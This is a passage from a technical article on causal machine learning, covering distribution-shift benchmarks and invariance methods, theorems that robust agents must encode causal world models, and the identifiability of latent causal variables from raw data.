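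IRM's advantage can be small even on coloured digits, the task Arjovsky and colleagues used to demonstrate it. In one version of the task from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM scored 72% and ordinary training 69% with 500 training examples, a difference not much larger than the spread between runs. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91% and 90%.

### Which part of the distribution changes

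A causal predictor needs no retraining if $P(Y \mid \text{causes of } Y)$ stays fixed. In 2023, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called WhyShift to study which shifts occur in tabular data, and reported that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ were the most prevalent kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes these shifts to missing variables and hidden confounders. It contrasts tables with images, where mostly the inputs change because people label the same object the same way wherever they see it.

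Nastl and Hardt found changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ in all 16 of their tasks. Their index of these changes ranges from 0.01 for lead in children's blood to 47 billion for the length of intensive care stays, so it is hard to say how large the changes are in practice.

Sometimes the mechanism itself differs from place to place. American states have different rules on who can get food stamps, so the same household may qualify in one state and not in another. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect such differences. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching in Tennessee but much less in California.

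In other cases the mechanism stays the same but a hidden cause changes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, propose this explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. If a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the target, a change in its distribution can alter $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ at once. The measured data may then contain nothing invariant for invariance methods to find.

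An invented example shows how this can favour a predictor that is causally wrong. Suppose an hour of tutoring raises a pupil's test score by one point, but schools with poorer pupils provide more tutoring and have lower scores. Pupils average 2 hours and a score of 70 at one school, and 6 hours and a score of 62 at another, and the hours have a variance of 1 within each school. Regression on equal numbers of pupils from both schools gives a slope of −1.4, as if tutoring lowered scores. A third school continues the trend, with averages of 10 hours and 54 points. For a pupil there with 10 hours of tutoring, the regression predicts 57.6, which is closer to the average of 54 than the 72 predicted by a line with the true causal slope of +1 through the same overall averages (4 hours and 66 points).

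A model with each school's average hours as an extra input would predict exactly 54, because it can separate the effect of an hour from the difference between schools. Reddy and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. Regression on one input, IRM and two other robustness methods all learned a slope with the wrong sign. Adding summary statistics for each environment recovered the right sign, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

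But suppose a charity pays for four extra hours per pupil at the first school. The causal slope correctly predicts a rise of 4 points. The regression predicts a fall of 5.6, and the model that uses school averages predicts a fall of 8. Nothing in the three schools' data shows that these two predictions would be wrong, because nobody there changed the amount of tutoring independently of poverty.

### How fair was the test?

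Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorem that a causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. A defender of causal prediction can agree, and add that the experiment therefore did not test the theorem. The strictly causal sets are too small to contain all the causes, and the arguably causal sets probably contain some effects. The checks for misclassified features moved only one feature at a time, which doesn't address a dozen missing causes. This is a fair objection to any conclusion about true causes, but it is less helpful to an analyst, who would have the same incomplete data and the same doubts about which features are causes.

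The shifts may also have been too mild for causal predictors to do better. At the clinic, the link between disease and coughing had to weaken by more than half before the causal predictor did better. Nastl and Hardt simulated increasing shifts in the target, the features or the hidden confounders. Using all the features worked best except when only the anticausal features shifted, and shifted strongly.

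Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks probably can't show which methods resist misleading correlations. In many benchmarks, the models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the test domain, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". This is unexpected if models rely on correlations that break in the test domain, because the models that exploit those correlations best should then lose the most accuracy. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift between domains exposes such reliance, and shows that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. An audit of the leading datasets found that most still show the pattern.

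Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of this kind of failure. A model learned to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Untreated patients don't have these tubes, so the clue is missing when the diagnosis matters.

Small choices in a benchmark can hide such a failure. In the usual coloured digits benchmark, colour mostly agrees with the label in training and disagrees with it in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that when researchers added another environment where colour agreed with the label, accuracy in the reversed environment remained far below the typical level. The gap was much smaller when colour disagreed with the label in the added environment, because the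 models had then seen both patterns.

Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for coherent groups of examples on which the pattern reverses, so that models that do better in the training domain do worse on the group. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Because the method looks for such groups, we can't infer from their size how often a deployed model would meet one, but their existence makes a good average less reassuring. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the pattern.

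The critics are right about what most benchmarks can't test, but the results still matter because a benchmark made from ordinary differences between states, hospitals and years is a reasonable guide to how the data will differ in another state, hospital or year.

### Where robustness methods have helped

One of the better positive results comes from intensive care. In 2025, Malte Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression, and a version of it for decision trees, to records of about 400,000 patients from nine databases. This consistently improved predictions for databases absent from training, especially those least like the training data. Anchor regression only limits how far the model relies on relationships that vary between hospitals, so the model can still use effects of the outcome as predictors.

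*CAFE* (2026) also uses causal structure as a guide instead of a filter. It builds new features from existing ones, favouring combinations that fit an approximate causal graph. On American census data, models with these features kept 91.4–95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival method that builds features from correlations gave worse results than the raw data in two of these three shifts. In artificial shifts that left the mechanisms unchanged, performance fell about a quarter to a third as much with CAFE as with the strongest correlation-based methods. These results don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested the effect of removing non-causal features altogether.

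The largest gains come from image datasets with one strong, known shortcut. In Waterbirds, most pictures show water birds against water and land birds against land, and the exceptions are the hard cases. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy 38.9% higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds and 49.5% higher on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. On coloured digits the gain was 6.6%. The method used a small number of unlabelled examples from the test domain, which pure domain generalization methods don't get. Several of the competing methods did worse than ordinary training.

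Large pretrained models can still rely on such shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images on pictures where a misleading correlation suggests the wrong answer. The best model was right 37.9% of the time. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### When to use which

For a new state or year in which nobody has interfered with the inputs, the evidence favours using every available feature. Nastl and Hardt explain that if two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people of the same kind have the same chance of the outcome in both, then the best prediction rule for one domain is also the best for the other. Extra features can make the assumption of equal chances more realistic, even if they aren't causes, because they distinguish more kinds of people.

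Leaving a feature out makes sense when there is a specific reason to expect its link with the target to break, as with the chest tubes. This requires knowledge about the feature that the training data may not supply. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) distinguishes shifts by size. When the shift is small, as between the ImageNet photo collection and its replication, models with better ordinary accuracy also do better on the shifted data. When the shift is larger, the training data may not determine which features a model should rely on. When it is extreme, nearly all predictive features are misleading, and any that still work are very difficult to learn.

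The case for a causal model is strongest when people will act on its predictions. In the 1990s, researchers predicted which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die, so that doctors could treat them at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The prediction was accurate as long as that policy continued, but acting on it by sending those patients home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

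Nastl and Hardt mention another case that may favour causal modelling, this one about how variables are defined. Researchers trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate, but models stayed surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into one clinical concept.

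## Planning, reuse and the proof that robust agents need a causal model

A model can predict accurately and still be unsafe to act on, like the one for pneumonia patients, and prediction benchmarks can't reveal this. A causal representation might be worth having because it helps an agent plan, saves relearning when something changes, or is necessary for coping with a wide enough range of changes.

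### Planning

As with the two genes, a joint distribution doesn't determine what happens when an agent changes a variable. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain and open umbrellas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains on 30% of days, and that a neighbour opens an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. One model has an arrow from rain to umbrella and stores these three numbers. A second model has the arrow reversed and stores the probability of an open umbrella (31%) and the probability of rain when the umbrella is open (77%) or closed (9%).

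| Question | Rain causes umbrella | Umbrella causes rain |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rain? | 30% | 30% |
| How likely is rain if we see that the umbrella is closed? | 9% | 9% |
| How likely is rain if we force the umbrella to stay closed? | 30% | 9% |

Both models predict the same observations, but a planner trying to prevent rain would take away the umbrella only under the second model, in which the umbrella causes rain.

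An agent that can experiment can also find this out by hiding the umbrella on randomly chosen days and seeing that rain is as common as before. It needs only a record of what followed each action, not a causal graph. But that record doesn't cover untried actions, and Bengio and colleagues stress that planning involves imagining such interventions. A machine with 20 on-off switches has more than a million settings. An agent that knows what each switch does and how the parts affect one another can predict the result of a setting it has never tried.

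### Relearning only what changed

Suppose the climate becomes wetter and it rains on 60% of days, while the neighbour's habits stay the same. Only one number changes in the first model, but all three change in the second. The probability of an open umbrella rises from 31% to 52%, and the probability of rain rises from 77% to 92% when the umbrella is open and from 9% to 25% when it is closed. A learner with the first model should therefore need less new data.

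Bengio and colleagues tested this with two variables, $A$ and $B$, where $A$ causes $B$ and each takes ten values. They trained a model with the correct arrow and one with the reversed arrow on enough data that both fitted equally well. Then they changed $P(A)$ at random and let both models learn from new examples one at a time. The correct model has to relearn 9 free numbers and the reversed model 99. Over 10,000 runs the correct model typically adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples. With more data, the two models reached the same accuracy. Bengio and colleagues also used the difference in speed as a clue to causal direction, by training a system to favour the arrow whose model adapts faster.

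Counting parameters doesn't fully explain the result. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the standard guarantees for gradient training typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. What matters is how far they have to move. After $T$ new examples, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2 / c + cB^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

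where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ the best setting for the new data, $c$ sets the step size, and $B$ limits the size of the gradient. Both models have the same $B$, so with the same $c$ the bounds differ only in the squared distance $\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$.

If the change affects the cause, the correct model has a large advantage. Models like these store probabilities as log-odds, and by Bayes' rule, a change in the log-odds of the cause produces an equal change in the log-odds of the cause given each value of the effect. In the wetter climate, the odds of rain rise by a factor of 3.5 overall, and by the same factor whether the umbrella is open or closed. The reversed model has to make this change once for every value of the effect. With $K$ values for each variable, the squared distance it has to move is at least $K$ times as large.

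If the change is to the effect, the reversed model can have the shorter distance to move. Suppose the neighbour starts opening the umbrella at random, whatever the weather. The correct model must then update its probability of an open umbrella twice, once for rainy days and once for dry days. The reversed model must update it only once, though it must also learn that the umbrella is no longer related to rain. With the numbers above, the correct model has the shorter distance only if the new probability of an open umbrella is between about 33% and 66%, so at 90% the reversed model is closer.

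Le Priol and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 20 values per variable. When they drew the original probabilities as Bengio and colleagues had, the correct model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The correct model's advantage was larger, so it was still faster on average when both kinds of change were equally common. When they drew the probabilities using a method that treats the two variables symmetrically, the correct model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect. Results were similar for normally distributed variables.

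*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) compared causal models with other modular models. The causal models adapted only slightly faster, although their updates were concentrated in the modules that an intervention had changed. The case for reuse is therefore strongest when causes change and new data are scarce, since a learner with plenty of new data can retrain.

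### The necessity theorem

A causal model can be useful for planning and reuse. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent needs one if it has to cope with a wide enough range of changes, because it can't do so by relying on other regularities alone.

In the proof, the environment is a set of variables with a causal graph that omits no common causes. The agent may observe some of the variables, then makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment changes through local interventions, which replace a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$ regardless of the other variables, for example by fixing the value, adding a constant to it, or switching yes and no. A mixture of interventions picks one of several at random with known probabilities. For each mixture, the agent is told what has changed and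 chooses a policy, a rule for deciding based on what it observes. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy for that mixture.

The results apply to almost all environments in which the best policy depends on how the environment behaves:

- If the agent's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, the policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly.
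- If its regret is never more than $\delta$, the policies determine an approximate causal model. For small $\delta$, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$. Every arrow in the recovered graph is real, but weak ones may be missing.
- Conversely, anyone with a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small $\varepsilon$ can work out policies with regret proportional to $\varepsilon$.

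"Almost all" excludes finely tuned exceptions. Suppose, for example, that $X$ changes only how widely $Y$ varies, and the utility is the decision plus $Y$. Then $X$ never changes the expected utility, so we can't learn anything about $X$ from the agent's decisions.

### How decisions reveal probabilities

A guessing game illustrates the proof. An agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing $Y$, which is 0 or 1, and sees nothing beforehand. We want to find $P(Y=1)$ from its guesses. When nobody interferes, the agent guesses 1, so we learn only that $P(Y=1)$ is at least a half.

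Now suppose we force $Y$ to 0 with probability $q$ and tell the agent what $q$ is. $Y$ is then 1 with probability $(1-q)\,P(Y=1)$, and the best guess changes from 1 to 0 when this falls below a half. If the agent's guess flips at $q = 0.375$, then

$$(1 - 0.375)\,P(Y=1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(Y=1) = 0.8$$

Repeating the game under other interventions reveals the graph. Let $X$ be another variable with values 0 and 1. If we hold $X$ at 1 and the guess flips at $q = 4/9$, then $P(Y=1)$ is 0.9 under that intervention. Suppose the agent guesses 0 from the start when we hold $X$ at 0. We then force $Y$ to 1 instead of 0, and a flip at $q = 1/6$ implies that $P(Y=0)$ is 0.6, so $P(Y=1)$ is 0.4. Changing $X$ changes the probability that $Y=1$, so $X$ is a cause of $Y$.

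We can now work out how often $X$ is 1, although the agent never guesses $X$. Without interference, $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.8, which must be an average of 0.9 and 0.4 weighted by how often $X$ is 1 and 0. This gives $P(X=1) = 0.8$. The general proof uses the same steps. It combines an intervention of interest with another that makes a different decision best, finds the mixture at which the decision flips, and solves for one unknown probability. It starts with the direct causes of the utility and works upstream, using the mechanisms it has already recovered.

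An agent with some regret may flip too early or too late. If it can lose up to 0.1 points per guess, the flip in the first game can occur between $q = 0.3125$ and $q = 0.4375$, and our estimate of $P(Y=1)$ will be between 0.73 and 0.89. Halving the regret to 0.05 narrows the estimate to between 0.76 and 0.84. If $X$ changed $P(Y=1)$ by only 0.02, we would fail to detect the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ at either level of regret.

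Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. They calculated the best decision for each intervention and had the simulated agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, their algorithm picked the correct graph from two possibilities in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulations suggest that the method works even when an agent's decisions are fairly far from optimal, but they involved no trained system.

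### The range of shifts

Low regret under every shift is a much stronger requirement than the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors. At the clinic, the predictor that used only smoking minimized the worst case, but a predictor using both inputs was more accurate when the link between disease and coughing had its original strength. An agent with low regret would have to match the better predictor under each shift, so it would need to know how the disease causes coughing and adjust when told that the link had changed.

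The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Nastl and Hardt's finding that predictors restricted to causes did no better on real data. Moving a model from one group of American states to another is a single shift, not every possible intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

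The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a label causes a feature, and we have unlimited training data, but all from one distribution observed without intervention. Without further assumptions, these data are compatible with both causal directions. If an algorithm could use them to make low-regret predictions under all local interventions on both variables, we could find the causal direction from its predictions, so no such algorithm can exist. Unlabelled data collected under the interventions could help, because intervening on the label changes the feature's distribution only if the label causes the feature.

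### Being told what has changed

In the theorem, the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received the same treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to work out how it affects diagnosis, without first trying random decisions on the patients.

They argue that this assumption makes their result stronger. An agent that copes with a shift without being told about it would also cope if told, since it could ignore the information, so the theorem covers that agent too. The argument is correct, but agents that cope without being told may not exist. In the guessing game, an agent that doesn't know $q$ has to make the same guess every time. If it always guesses 1, it is always wrong when $q = 1$.

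A real agent would usually have to infer the shift from what it observes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats the unknown shift as one more hidden quantity. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of planning when the agent can't see the whole state of its environment. The agent assigns probabilities to combinations of states and shifts and updates them as it observes more. The paper proves that the value of a plan still has the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. But it gives the agent a causal model at the start, so it shows how an agent could use such a model under uncertainty, not that the agent needs one.

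### Decisions that affect the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an online commentary, explains that this and the other main assumption together mean the decision must affect the utility directly. Diagnosing a disease meets this condition because naming the disease doesn't change it, but prescribing a drug doesn't, because the drug works by changing the patient. The original theorem therefore excludes most of what we ordinarily call planning.

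Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Mediation means that the decision works through other variables. Their examples include a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products. They also extend the result to POMDPs and to environments with several agents. With several agents, a single robust agent is enough, under certain conditions, to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the others.

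The algorithm still relies on substantial assumptions. An earlier, shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), assumes that the agent is optimal and that we already know which variables the decision directly affects. The algorithm then recovers the mechanisms of all variables except the ones directly affected. For a robot, the missing mechanisms would include how its arm moves the things it touches, which someone planning the robot's actions would most want to know.

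### Variables chosen in advance

All of these proofs take the causal variables as given. The person reconstructing the model has to know what the variables are, how to intervene on each one, and how the utility depends on its direct causes, though the agent need not observe all the variables. Richens and Everitt justify assuming a complete set of variables by appealing to Reichenbach's common cause principle, so their result has the same exceptions as the principle, such as entangled particles.

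They present the theorem as a justification for causal representation learning, because it shows that strong robustness requires causal knowledge. This is fair, but the theorem doesn't establish which variables an agent should extract from a camera image, or whether any method could find them. It also depends on the choice of variables, because the shifts it covers are defined in terms of them. Fixing $A$ while leaving $B$ alone is a local intervention if we describe a system by $A$ and $B$, but may not be if we describe it by $A + B$ and $A - B$.

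### New goals in a familiar environment

A related theorem concerns agents given new goals instead of new environments. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and reach. Each goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as fetching a part, fitting it and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent achieves every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest possible probability.

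What we recover from this agent is the transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The method again asks the agent to choose between two options. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 80% of the time. We offer the agent a choice between two goals for a run of 100 presses: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing. If it is optimal, its choice switches when $k$ is close to 80. In general, the error of the recovered probability is at most

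$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,[1 - P_{ss'}(a)]}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.8 and goals of depth 101, the bound is 0.057 for an optimal agent and 0.08 for one that may be only half as successful. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about the environment if it can pursue long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its optimal policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

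The experiments applied the method to agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original proof covers only agents that never act at random and can see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both conditions. For agents that randomize, however, the estimates are less accurate and $\delta$ has to be below a half. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, with at most two alternatives in each. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with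 episodic resets*, prove a similar result for partly hidden environments that can be restarted. Restarting lets an investigator test the agent repeatedly from approximately the same situation.

A model of this kind contains less causal information than the one in the earlier theorem. Suppose a robot controls a heater in a room with a thermometer, and the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading change together at each step. To achieve any goal with the heater, the robot only needs to know how each heater setting changes the pair, not whether the temperature determines the reading or the reverse. The direction matters only if something else interferes, such as someone holding a match under the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

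### What a policy shows about an agent's internals

Both theorems are about what we can infer from an agent's behaviour. The first paper says that a robust agent "must have learned a causal model", and that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one. The second paper is more careful, and says its theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning.

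In the guessing game, for example, the agent could be a card printed with the rule "guess 1 if $q$ is below 0.375, otherwise guess 0", with further lines for the cases in which we hold $X$ fixed. Anyone who knows the rules of the game can calculate from the card that $P(Y=1)$ is 0.8 and that $X$ causes $Y$. But the card has no separate entry for either fact, and somebody would have to do the calculation before using it for a different task. A representation in the sense of causal representation learning would have identifiable parts for $X$, $Y$ and the mechanism between them.

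Such a card would be too big to be practical for larger problems. A local intervention can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, switch its value, fix it at 0 or fix it at 1. With 20 variables, these four options give over a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. An agent that handles all of them has to compute its decisions from something much smaller than a list, and it could store what it needs compactly as 20 separate mechanisms. This makes an internal causal model more plausible, but this argument from size isn't part of either theorem, and some other compact program might produce the same decisions.

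Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have an accurate model of its environment but not show it in its behaviour, because it plans badly. Its regret is then high, and the theorem doesn't apply. Researchers can also look for models inside a network directly, usually by changing an internal feature and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular as evidence for a world model, because requiring the agent to respond well to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

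## When causal variables can be recovered from raw data

The theorems about robust agents start with variables already chosen. Cameras and gene sequencers provide only raw measurements, and many sets of variables may fit the same measurements equally well. The first question is therefore whether the data determine the causal variables at all.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the observations. One of their counterexamples is a simulated coin. The computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number isn't negative. The probability of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$. It is 84% both for $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and for $\mu = \sigma = 2$, so no number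 of tosses can distinguish the two settings. Identifiability is a property of the model, so neither a better algorithm nor more data can make up for its absence.

### Grades of recovery

The strictest realistic standard is component-wise recovery, which leaves open only the order of the variables and the scale of each one. Writing $\hat{S}_j$ for the learned variables, this means

$$\hat{S}_j = \psi_j(S_{\pi(j)})$$

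Here $\pi$ is a reordering and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of a single variable. Recording altitude in feet, or as a logarithm, counts as success by this standard.

Block recovery is a weaker standard that requires each learned block to be an invertible function of one true block, but allows the coordinates inside it to be mixed. For example, a learner might represent a ball's position and speed by two numbers that each depend on both. Li and colleagues think this standard is often more realistic.

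When variables cause one another, a learned variable may also mix the true variable with its causes. Suppose a learner recovers altitude $A$ (in metres) correctly but replaces temperature $T$ with $T + 0.0065A$. Meteorologists use this quantity to compare stations as if they were all at sea level. But setting it to a constant is not a perfect intervention on temperature, because high places would still be colder than low ones.

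### Rotating two Gaussian variables

The basic obstacle already appears with two independent latent variables, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and linear mixing $X = GS$, where $G$ is an invertible matrix. The latent variables have the joint density

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}\right)$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the variables by an angle $\theta$:

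$$S_1' = S_1\cos\theta - S_2\sin\theta, \qquad S_2' = S_1\sin\theta + S_2\cos\theta$$

A rotation changes neither distances nor areas, so $S_1'$ and $S_2'$ have exactly the same joint density and are also independent. If $R$ is the rotation matrix, then

$$X = GS = (GR^{-1})\,S'$$

A learner who proposes $S'$ and $GR^{-1}$ therefore predicts exactly the same data as one who proposes $S$ and $G$. When the rotation is 45°, each proposed variable is an equal mixture of the true ones. The same rotation left the covariances unchanged in factor models of intelligence. Means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution, so here the rotation leaves the whole distribution unchanged.

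Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With ten latent variables and ten measurements, $G$ has 100 unknown entries, but the data supply only 55 variances and covariances. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that the rotation can't be ruled out even if interventions target every latent variable except two independent Gaussian ones with equal variance. The same ambiguity affects many generative neural networks, which assume independent Gaussian latent variables.

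Independent variables can be recovered from linear mixtures if at most one of them is Gaussian. For example, two independent variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, in which the coordinates are dependent: when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Only the original axes make the coordinates independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this idea to separate linear mixtures, such as recordings of several people speaking at once. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full proof that, under these conditions, only the order, scale, sign and average of the sources remain undetermined.

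ICA alone can't recover the causal variables. In a linear causal model, the independent quantities are the noise terms $U$, and the latent variables are $S = MU$, where the matrix $M$ encodes the causal arrows. The data are then $X = GMU$. ICA can recover $U$ and the product $GM$, but it can't separate the mixing matrix $G$ from $M$. When the causal variables are measured directly, there is no $G$, and the absence of causal loops is enough to match each noise term to its variable. The causal discovery method LiNGAM works this way.

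### Impossibility with nonlinear mixing

Nonlinear mixing removes the help that non-Gaussian variables give. In the early 1950s Georges Darmois found a way to turn any two continuous measurements into independent ones. Take the altitude $X_1$ and temperature $X_2$ of weather stations, and define

$$Z = P(X_2 \leq x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

$Z$ is a station's temperature percentile among stations at the same altitude. At every altitude, a tenth of the stations are in the coldest tenth, and the same holds for any other percentile range, so $Z$ is independent of altitude. Altitude and $Z$ together determine the temperature, so they qualify as the two independent "sources" of the data. We could get different pairs of sources by starting from temperature and using a station's altitude percentile among equally warm stations, or by starting from any smooth mixture of altitude and temperature.

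Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and that these solutions differ in non-trivial ways. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it an absurd consequence that any measured variable could count as one of the sources on the basis of independence alone.

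A theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) applies this to disentanglement. For any two or more independent latent variables with joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ nearly everywhere. A perfectly disentangled representation of $z$ is therefore a completely entangled representation of $f(z)$, and we can't tell from the data which of the two generated them.

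We can build such a function from the Gaussian rotation by converting each variable to a standard normal one, rotating, and converting back. If both variables are uniform between 0 and 1, a 45° rotation leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) where it is but moves (0.5, 0.9) to about (0.18, 0.82). The two points differ only in the second variable, yet both new coordinates change. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) concludes more broadly that no assumption about the latent distribution alone is enough to recover the variables if every observation is an independent draw from that distribution.

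The theorem doesn't rule out unsupervised learning of good variables. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. They conclude that success requires assumptions about both the method and the data, and that researchers should state them. The theorem also covers only continuous variables. It doesn't apply to the discrete latent variables behind the seesaw images because they have no density to rotate.

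### How change breaks the tie

Data from a second environment can rule out the rotated variables. Suppose that $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent and standard normal in the first environment, and that the variance of $S_1$ rises to 4 in the second. After a 45° rotation, the rotated variables have covariance $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$ in the second environment, so a learner who requires independence in both environments can reject them.

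This also helps when the mixing is nonlinear. The density of the observation $x$ is the density of the latent variables times a factor that describes how $G$ stretches space. $G$ is the same in both environments, so the factor cancels when we compare them:

$$\log\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)} = \log\frac{p_2(s)}{p_1(s)} = \tfrac{3}{8}\,s_1^2 - \log 2$$

A learner can estimate the left-hand side without knowing $G$, for instance by training a classifier to predict which environment an observation came from. The right-hand side contains only $s_1$. So the learner recovers the size of $S_1$, but not its sign, from data that $G$ may have distorted in any smooth and invertible way. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the simplest models of this type recover only the squares of the sources.

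### The linear case, worked through

When the latent variables affect one another, a learner can't look for variables that are independent everywhere. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, solved this problem for linear mechanisms and linear mixing. Take two latent variables and two measurements:

$$S_1 := U_1, \qquad S_2 := S_1 + U_2, \qquad X_1 = S_1 + S_2, \qquad X_2 = S_1 + 2S_2$$

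The noise terms have variance 1. We can write the mechanisms as the rows of a matrix $B$ that turns the latent variables into noise, $BS = U$, and undo the mixing with a matrix $H$, so that $S = HX$:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The useful quantity is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the measurements, $\Theta$. If $b_i$ is the $i$-th row of $B$, written as a column, then

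$$\Theta = H^\top B^\top B H = \sum_i (H^\top b_i)(H^\top b_i)^\top$$

There is one term for each mechanism, as in the causal factorization. An intervention on one latent variable replaces one row $b_i$ with a new row $\tilde{b}_i$, and all other terms cancel when we subtract the matrix from before the intervention:

$$\Theta_{\text{after}} - \Theta_{\text{before}} = (H^\top \tilde{b}_i)(H^\top \tilde{b}_i)^\top - (H^\top b_i)(H^\top b_i)^\top$$

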